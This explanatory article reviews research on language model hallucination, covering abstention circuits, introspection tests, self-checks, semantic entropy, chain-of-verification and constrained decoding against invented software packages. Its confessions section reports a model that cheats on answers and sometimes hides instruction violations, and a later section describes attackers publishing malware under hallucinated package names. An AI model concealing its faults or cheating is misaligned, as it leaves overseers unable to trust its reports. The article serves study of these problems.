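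The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an AUROC above 0.5 in all 30 combinations of model and question set. But it was often still positive, meaning the model still leaned towards answering. The share of unanswerable questions where this happened ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find which parts of the models were responsible, the researchers gave every attention head and feed-forward part a gate that could scale its output between zero and full strength. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them in another. A part counted as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and as promoting commitment if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close.

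A median of 5.2% of the parts met one of these conditions, and the paper calls these parts together the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The commitment parts were concentrated in earlier layers than the abstention parts. On average, the margin grew towards an answer until about 80% of the way through the model. When the model abstained, the margin dropped steeply only after that point.

The researchers tested these roles by amplifying each group to as much as three times its normal strength. They also trained a small separate network to decide from the circuit's activity when to abstain. The table shows the average results. The last figure in the middle column is not in the paper. It is calculated from the network's accuracy by assuming that half the questions were answerable, an assumption that fits the other published figures.

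| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention parts amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment parts amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Separate network decides | about 25% | 12.7% |

Amplification changed how often the models abstained but not how well they chose when to abstain, much like the different prompts that Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini. The separate network chose better, mostly by answering questions that the model would have declined needlessly. It reduced unsupported answers modestly. It also improved decisions on two question sets that it hadn't trained on, for all ten models and two larger ones.

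Amplifying the abstention parts 1,000-fold didn't eliminate answers to unanswerable questions, but amplifying the commitment parts tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention parts act as a late correction that is often too weak.

The labels are slightly too simple, though. Removing the "commitment" parts made the models answer more often, changing 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way. These parts seem to help the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions rather than simply push them to answer.

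The study covers only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. It doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as Kalai's birthday, where the model has to detect a gap in its own knowledge.

### Testing whether a model can report its internal state

A model may be unable to describe a process that it carries out successfully. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined two parallel processes to get the correct answer, 95. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5.

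When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the model had probably learned the explanation from text written by people. It had learned separately how to do the sum. A model's account of how it arrived at a date or a citation could likewise be wrong, even if the date or citation is right.

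This is a failure of introspection. A model introspects when it gives a report that depends on its internal state and that nobody could infer from the text alone. Introspection is hard to test because researchers usually don't know what the correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by putting a known concept into the model.

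For one concept, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison prompt. Lindsey then added the result, a list of numbers representing "all caps", to the model's activity during another conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. The model said that it did and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have given the concept away.

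When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. Other Claude models did so less often. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and notes that the models may have invented other details in their reports, such as the claim that a thought felt intense.

In a test closer to the problem of hallucination, Lindsey planted an out-of-place word, "bread", in the model's previous answer and asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before that answer, the model said the word was intentional. It seems to have used its earlier internal state as well as the text to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

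*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on open models and looked for the mechanism. Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms. The researchers then removed the activity pattern associated with refusing requests, because they suspected training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. Detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms on 7.3% of trials. The model both detected and correctly named the injected concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

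The reported mechanism for detecting injections resembles the one for recognizing familiar names. Some features promote the answer "No" by default, and features that respond to the injection suppress them. Models that had only been pretrained lacked this ability. In OLMo-3.1-32B, it appeared only after a form of preference fine-tuning, the kind of training that Goldberg had proposed for "don't hallucinate", even though the preference data had nothing to do with detecting injections. Training on example answers alone didn't produce it.

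Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such tests show. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials with an injection, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but don't change its internal activity.

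Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed the original test, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. But they also reported many of the gaslight trials as injections. When they could also answer that the prompt had manipulated them, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

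They also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels based on their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to define the internal pattern, so that the meaning of the text no longer revealed that pattern, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. The models could therefore have succeeded by reading the text, without access to their own activity.

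No direct reply to Singh and colleagues appears to have been published. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which they cite, came earlier and answers a different objection, that injected concepts merely make a model more likely to say yes. For some pairs of concepts, pushing the model's activity in either of two opposite directions triggered detection, which a simple bias towards "yes" can't explain. But a general detector of oddness would also be expected to respond to disturbances in many directions.

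Even a good detector of unusual activity might not help much with hallucination. An injected concept disturbs the model from outside, but the model learned to write plausible dates in pretraining, so a made-up date may involve nothing unusual to detect.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) also criticises earlier tests for failing to separate introspection from general knowledge, but its own results favour introspection. Models were asked to predict their own behaviour, such as the fifth word of their answer to a prompt or their choice in an ethical dilemma, without first reasoning in writing. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

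That is some evidence that a model has information about itself that other models lack, in line with the small effect that Kadavath and colleagues found for P(IK). It doesn't settle the dispute, because a model could predict its next words by partly working them out, without observing its own state. Predicting an answer is also a different ability from knowing whether it is correct. A model could correctly predict that it will answer "3 July" without knowing that the date is wrong.

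### Training a model to know what it knows

Self-reports improve with training. Park and colleagues' method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model and adds a little random noise to each copy's weights. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in separate conversations, answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows the answers. A right answer with a "yes" earns 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earns 0, and any answer with a "no" earns 1. ESMA then moves the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well, and repeats the process.

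Right and wrong answers get the same score when the model reports "no", so it gains nothing by deliberately answering wrong and then saying it didn't know. That strategy would work well if the score depended only on whether the report matched the result.

The five open models in the main comparison had a d′ between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterwards. The table shows the change for Qwen2.5 3B in numbers per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

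| Qwen2.5 3B | Said yes, right | Said yes, wrong | Said no, right | Said no, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 10 | 27 | 54 |
| After | 36 | 15 | 15 | 33 |

If the model answered only when it said yes, its coverage would rise from 18% to 51% and its false-answer rate would fall from 54% to 30%. Part of this improvement comes from the model getting more answers right overall, 51 instead of 36, but the rise in d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 shows that its self-reports also became more informative. This small model's d′ was slightly higher than that of any of the three commercial models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on only 4% of the questions it claimed to know.

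Park and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned which trivia questions look difficult. They first taught the models invented facts, then applied ESMA using only real trivia, and found that the models had become better at judging whether they knew the invented facts. The gains extended to other question sets, to languages other than English, and to a prompt not used in training that invited the models to answer "I don't know".

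Consistency is easier to train than accuracy, because the training doesn't need correct answers to compare against. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had two models invent tasks and judge eight times whether each task was feasible for them. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. On a test of how consistently the models classified their own tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 33.6% to 43.1%, a relative gain that the paper's summary reports as 28%. This doesn't show that the judgements became more accurate, because a model that always overrates itself is perfectly consistent.

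SelfAware, an outside test made up of answerable and unanswerable questions, gives better evidence. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But SelfAware mostly tests whether a model can recognise a question that nobody can answer. ESMA's trivia questions all have answers, so its results on them are more relevant to a user who asks for a stranger's birthday.

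## Asking a model to check what it has already written

ESMA changes a model's weights. Most users can't do that, but they can ask a model about an answer it has already given. How well this works depends on what they ask and on whether the first answer is in the model's context when it replies.

Invented references are a useful test case because whether a paper exists is fairly easy to check. When Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Each was plausible on its own, but anyone who saw all three would know that at least two were false. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references entered papers in four large online collections in 2025.

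### Asking who wrote a paper that may not exist

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, including Kalai, (2023) tested whether a model's own answers could reveal which references it had made up. They picked 200 computer science topics at random and had six models list five references on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They then searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The rates for the other four models, GPT-3 and three versions of Llama 2, were between 66% and 77%.

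Each model then checked its own titles in two ways. For the direct check, the researchers asked whether the paper existed, ten times in each of three wordings, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect check, they asked in three separate conversations who wrote the paper, so that the model couldn't see its earlier replies. They then had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped.

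In the paper's example, a model answered "yes" when asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one conversation and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

If a model names different authors for the same title in separate conversations, that suggests it invented the paper. Training text usually gives a real paper's title together with its authors, so a model that has learned both tends to repeat the same names. An invented title has no authors to recall, so the model spreads its probability over many plausible names, as it did over dates for Kalai's birthday, and its answers vary. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who both answer "yes" may only be agreeing with the question, but they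 are unlikely to invent the same detailed description.

For GPT-4, the two kinds of question worked about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct wording. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining both kinds gave the best result for every model, but neither kind worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

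The indirect question fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, when asked three times who wrote it, named Hillier and Lieberman each time. They wrote the real "Introduction to Operations Research". If a model gives one list of authors 70% of the time, three answers will all agree on that list about 34% of the time (0.7³), whether or not the book exists. The question can also make a real book look invented, because a model may have learned the title without learning who wrote it.

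Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and they acknowledge that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate. They wanted to learn about hallucination in general. They argue that because a model's answers can often separate real references from invented ones, changing how models generate text could reduce hallucination without changing what the models have learned. The results support this for references, but the evidence came from comparing several conversations, which a model can't do while writing a single list of references.

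Newer systems have long since replaced these models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases. The share that counted as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%. Most of the ten are small, cheap models, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest models perform.

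Naser ran the prompts three times instead of asking about authors. Of the references that appeared in at least two runs, 88.9% matched real works, compared with 58% of all the references collected. Repetition is informative, but about one in nine repeated references had no match. Some of those may exist, because a model with web search checked a sample of 75 references and found 8 real works that the databases had missed. Keeping only repeated references also discards real ones that appear once.

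### Measuring how much the answers differ

Lists of authors are easy to compare, but answers in full sentences can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that accounts for this. They sampled ten answers to the same question, then grouped them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would be grouped together. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged which answers implied each other.

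Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The main version of the method calculates p from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of the sampled answers in each group and works about as well. If nine of ten answers mean one thing and the tenth means another, the simpler version gives

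−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

If the answers split 4, 3 and 3, it gives

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give about 2.30. This works only if the software samples at random. If it always picked the most probable token, it would produce the same answer ten times, and the entropy would be 0 even for a guess.

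The researchers tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school maths. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for a version of P(True), the self-assessment that Kadavath and colleagues introduced. An entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning improved the predictions.

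Grouping answers can also cause false alarms. When asked for the start date of BSkyB's digital service, one model gave 1 October 1998 in some answers and only 1998 in others. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

A more serious limit is that semantic entropy misses an error the model repeats every time. If a model has learned a popular myth and gives it in all ten answers, the answers form one group with p = 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0, the same as for a fact the model knows well. More samples don't help, because the method measures whether the answers agree, not whether they are true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, and treat errors learned from training text as a separate problem.

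Consistent errors are common in newer models too. Kalai and colleagues tested a two-answer safeguard, which is a similar check that takes less computation. For most of the wrong answers it let through, the model had judged that its two answers agreed. Computation also limits the fuller measure, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, even before grouping them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the fuller measure with less computation.

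### How one mistake leads to another

A model can also make a false claim that it would reject in a separate conversation. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the number 9677, which is prime. GPT-4 answered that it wasn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

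"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and another asked whether any US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, so they gave an answer before writing any of the steps needed to reach it. That first word stayed in the text, and the models continued with an explanation that fitted it.

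ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%. When the researchers asked each model about the false claims from its explanations in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Many of these errors therefore didn't come from gaps in the models' knowledge, which makes them hallucinations but not confabulations.

However, the figures overstate how well the models could judge their own work. They cover only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The claims were also unusually easy to check. A model can test a factor by division and look up a flight in the list it was given, but it can't check a stranger's birthday by either method.

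Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their error rates, to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a claim it could reject when asked about it separately. Newer reasoning models are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word, but they can still go wrong after an early mistake. Some models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, for example, built a solution on an invented fact.

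### When a review makes answers worse

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model only needs a chance to reconsider, as the snowballing results might suggest. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems and then answered again, with no outside information at any stage. The table shows the percentage of right answers on school maths problems and on multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

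| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, maths | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, common sense | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
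| Llama-2-70B, common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model did worse after reviewing its answers. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's first review must have turned at least 37.7 right answers per 100 questions into wrong ones, about half of its right answers. The true number is higher if the review also corrected some errors. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time over two reviews. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

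A review could improve GPT-4's maths score only slightly, because its first answers were wrong on just 4.5% of questions. Two rounds of review turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 6.5% of questions. The losses for GPT-4-Turbo are less certain, because the researchers tested it on only 200 questions of each kind. With that sample, a one-point difference is two questions.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that in some of them, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched. With this check, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but the check requires already having the correct answer, in which case there is no need to ask the model.

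"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" suggests that asking a model to review its answer hints that something is wrong. The common-sense questions in the study offer several plausible options, so a model that doubts its first choice can easily find another. The wording of the request affected the score, but none of the three review prompts tested on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 raised it above the score for the first answers.

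On the maths problems, taking the most common of several independent answers worked better than debate. A single ChatGPT answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies of ChatGPT that debated their answers, producing nine responses in total, got 83.0% right, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

Other researchers dispute the general conclusion. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position in its title. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of how to build reasoning models, cites work in which models could correct themselves when given neutral prompts and run at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes the software pick the most probable token. These conditions can't fully explain the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues used the same temperature and a neutral prompt with GPT-4-Turbo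 and Llama-2, and both models still did worse.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

A model that reads its own draft may simply repeat the mistakes in it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by separating the check from the draft. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, for example, it lists Hillary Clinton.
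2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question without seeing the draft. Here it correctly answers Chicago.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a new version, which leaves Clinton out.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, without a search tool. On 56 questions that asked for people of a given profession born in a given city, the model's drafts averaged 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones per question. Chain-of-Verification cut this to 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong. It removed about three-quarters of the wrong names but also about a third of the correct ones, and 64% of the remaining names were wrong.

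The trade-off was better for biographies. The average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, while an automatic fact-checker's score rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. The check therefore cut the unsupported facts in each biography from about 7 to 4, while the supported ones stayed at about 9. On a set of 418 general questions, the method produced more correct answers and a smaller share of errors.

Hiding the draft accounts for part of the gain. On the biographies, the score was 60.8% when the model wrote and answered its questions in one pass with the draft in view, and 63.7% when it answered each question separately with the draft hidden. Adding an explicit comparison with the draft raised the score to 71.4%.

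Only about 17% of the names in the model's draft lists of people were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate check questions correctly. As in the snowballing study, it could answer a simple question about a claim it had got wrong in a longer text.

Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions as checks, with 22% of the names right on a harder set of lists, compared with 19%. The difference is small and comes from 55 questions, but it is in the same direction as the results for references from ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

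These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. A maths problem usually needs a chain of reasoning, so a model reviewing its solution has to judge the whole chain. A list or a biography consists of separate facts, and the model can recall each one without looking at the others.

Newer reasoning models also learn to review their work while they reason. *Scaling of Search and Learning* describes a published example from OpenAI's o1 in which words such as "No" and "Wait" mark the points where the model identifies a mistake and changes its approach. Zhang and colleagues had suggested training on examples of this kind. Such review is well suited to correcting a calculation, which the model can redo, but less suited to correcting a birthday it never learned. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, yet the two-answer safeguard caught about two-thirds of its wrong answers, so its own reasoning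 had left many detectable errors uncorrected.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report faults in its own answers (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). After the model gave its main answer, the researchers asked it for a "confession", in which it listed everything the answer should have achieved, judged whether it had done so and described any uncertainties.

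A separate model rewarded the confession only for honesty, and this reward did not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that had cheated on the main answer could therefore keep its reward for that answer and earn more by admitting that it had cheated. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should learn to be honest because admitting a fault is usually easier than inventing a convincing denial.

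Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. That isn't the share of faults it concealed, which would have to leave out the cases where it did nothing wrong. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives separate figures for five tests of hallucination:

| Percentage of cases | Confessed | Did not confess |
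|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2 | 2.9 |
| Answer contained no hallucination | 11.0 | 42.2 |

The model flagged about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its flags were false. Withholding every flagged answer would have cut the share of answers with a hallucination from about 44% to 6%, but it would also have removed about a fifth of the sound answers. These calculations are approximate because the four figures they use add up to only 95.3%.

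This is a much better result than the self-reports that Park and colleagues collected from three commercial models, but the tests were very different. OpenAI designed its tests to provoke faults, and hallucinations provoked this way may be easy for a model to detect. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that the model confessed less reliably to such mistakes than to deliberate misbehaviour. Undetected mistakes are the main risk for someone who asks for an obscure date.

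A confession also doesn't always mean that the model has found a fault. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested whether ordinary models would confess to faults that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, and two Qwen models did so on 1 of 40 each. Some of Llama's confessions may be true, since ordinary models do invent citations. But it confessed to promoting itself almost as often, which suggests that it tends to accept accusations in general.

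A confession also leaves the false statement in the main answer. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it. Human checkers could still use confessions to find the answers most likely to need their attention.

### Reviewing with a search tool

These methods can bring out knowledge the first answer didn't use, or show that the model's answers vary, but they can't supply a fact, such as a birthday, that was missing from its training text. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer for this reason, particularly in fields such as engineering, where details are specialised and change often.

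With a search tool, the model can answer the same check question, such as where a politician was born, from a web page instead of its own memory. The page can contradict an error that the model would repeat every time. Readers can also check the page themselves instead of relying on the model's report.

In the biography test, Llama 65B scored 71.4% when it used Chain-of-Verification to check its answers from memory, while Perplexity AI, an early search-based service, scored 61.6%. But Perplexity did better on very rare facts, which a model is least likely to have learned.

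OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5 Thinking follow a similar pattern, although they compare answers written with and without web access, not reviews of a draft. In a test on biographies, the hallucination rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. On questions about general concepts, where the model already did well, the rate fell only from 1.1% to 0.7%.

Searching for a reference can expose an invention that the model might repeat if asked again. GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman as authors of a nonexistent book in all three conversations, so asking a fourth time would probably have produced the same names. A search for the exact title found nothing.

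## Choosing from a closed list: the case of invented software packages

Searching for a title can expose an invented reference after the model has written it. If a complete list of the real items exists, software can instead prevent the model from writing anything that's not on the list. Software packages are a useful test of this approach. A package is ready-made code that a programmer installs by name, for example by typing "pip install" followed by the name. Public registries list these names, with PyPI covering Python and npm covering JavaScript.

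Models that write code sometimes rely on packages that don't exist, an error called package hallucination. An attacker can publish malware under one of these invented names. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that a researcher published a harmless package under the invented name "huggingface-cli", and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

### How often models invent packages

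In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the rest were tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. Few samples included install commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages were needed. They then looked up every name in the package registries. Of the 2.23 million packages recommended, 19.7% didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for the open ones.

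The researchers tested whether these errors were random by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and running each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Comparing several answers, as semantic entropy does, would therefore miss many of these errors. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens didn't help either.

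The researchers tried three remedies on two small open models. For retrieval, they added statements about relevant real packages to the prompt. For the self-check, they asked the model whether each name was valid. If it said no, they had it answer again, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on answers collected in the main experiment, after removing those with invented names. The table shows the percentage of recommended packages that didn't exist.

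| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Retrieval | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Self-check | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| All three | 2.4 | 9.3 |

The self-check barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to call any name valid. Fine-tuning worked best but cut the share of programming test problems that DeepSeek Coder solved at the first attempt from 51.4% to 25.3%.

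Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, and all five models invented the same 104 names. The best model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had also scored 3.6%, but the comparison is rough because Churilov took the names from the code instead of asking the models for them. Churilov's models had no search tool. In *Slopsquatting*, a 100-task test by the security company TrendAI, coding agents that could reason and search the web invented about half as many packages as models without those aids.

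Checks for invented packages can flag real ones by mistake. For example, code that uses the Python package Pillow imports it as "PIL", so looking up the import name can make correct code seem hallucinated. Earlier versions of Churilov's study made this mistake, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that some evaluations also count Python's built-in modules as invented because PyPI doesn't list them. In their tests of small models, this raised the Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such miscounts, but the older Python figures may be somewhat too high.

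### Blocking every name that isn't on the list

None of the three remedies brought the rate to zero. Constrained decoding can do so, because it blocks every next token that would take the output outside an allowed set. It works in a loop:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
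4. It picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to the first step.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 to a nonexistent package, 0.30 to a real package A, 0.15 to a real package B and 0.05 to other nonexistent names. For simplicity, treat each name as a single token. If only A and B are on the list, their sum is 0.45, and rescaling gives

A: 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

B: 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33

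The model would have written an invented name 55% of the time, and now it can't.

Most names consist of several tokens, so the software has to check unfinished names. It allows a token only if adding it can still lead to a listed name, and it allows the name to end only when it matches a listed name. If the list contains only "requests" and "requests-cache", the model can stop after "requests" or continue with "-cache", but it can't write "requests-pro".

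Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *PackMonitor* to the 706,618 names then on PyPI. Their software turns on the block only after the model has written "pip install", so it doesn't affect explanations or ordinary code. They tested five open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. The block reduced the share of recommended packages that didn't exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero, but answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate.

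If the list is correct, the design guarantees zero invented names wherever the block is on. A model could still write one elsewhere, such as in a sentence or in a separate file of required packages. The comparison with other methods is more informative. The table shows the counts for CodeLlama over 1,000 rounds of testing per method.

| Method | Packages recommended | Invented | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
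| None | 1,004 | 63 | 941 |
| Retrieval | 690 | 41 | 649 |
| Self-check | 502 | 20 | 482 |
| Retrieval and self-check | 231 | 3 | 228 |
| Block | 1,514 | 0 | 1,514 |

Retrieval and the self-check together cut the share of invented packages to 1.3%, but the model also recommended only a quarter as many real ones. The block caused no such drop. The exact counts matter less because the test creates new prompts as it runs, so the methods faced different questions.

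Preparing the block is also quick for a list of names. Liu and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds to build the search structure for about 700,000 names and less than a tenth of a second to load it afterwards, so a developer could easily update it every day. Constraints based on a grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language, can take much longer to prepare. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes earlier methods as impractical where the grammar changes often. After preparation, the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) runs at close to the speed of unconstrained generation.

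### A real package can still be the wrong one

The block guarantees validity (the package exists) but not correctness (the package suits the task). Liu and colleagues counted how many recommended packages existed, but not how many were useful. The models' scores on a standard programming test were unchanged, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the block being off while the models write ordinary code. That result shows that the block does no harm elsewhere, but it is little evidence of how well the models chose packages.

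Djire and colleagues propose a score that covers both. For each task, they compile a reference set from the package the task was based on and the real packages with the most similar descriptions. A model scores well if its recommendations fall within this set and cover much of it, and an empty answer scores zero. The score is imperfect because two packages with similar descriptions may do different things, but it would penalise a model for recommending an irrelevant real package. The researchers tested seven defences, but not a block on unlisted names, so how such a block would score is unknown.

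If neither A nor B can do the job, the model in the example must still recommend one of them, and the rescaled probabilities don't show the problem. If the model had given A only 0.002, B 0.001 and invented names the remaining 0.997, rescaling would produce the same 0.67 and 0.33. The 0.67 is A's share of the probability left after blocking, so a developer shouldn't read it as confidence that A is right.

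The sum before rescaling, 0.45 in one case and 0.003 in the other, is more informative. A program could record it and stop when it is very low. But the sum can also be low when the model would have misspelled the right name, so the cut-off would need testing.

### Why the list needs "none of these"

A list that includes "none of these" gives the model a correct answer when nothing else fits. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to invented names, 0.02 to A, 0.01 to B and 0.07 to "none of these". Blocking the invented names and rescaling the rest raises "none of these" to 0.70, A to 0.20 and B to 0.10. Without that option, the model would recommend A two times out of three.

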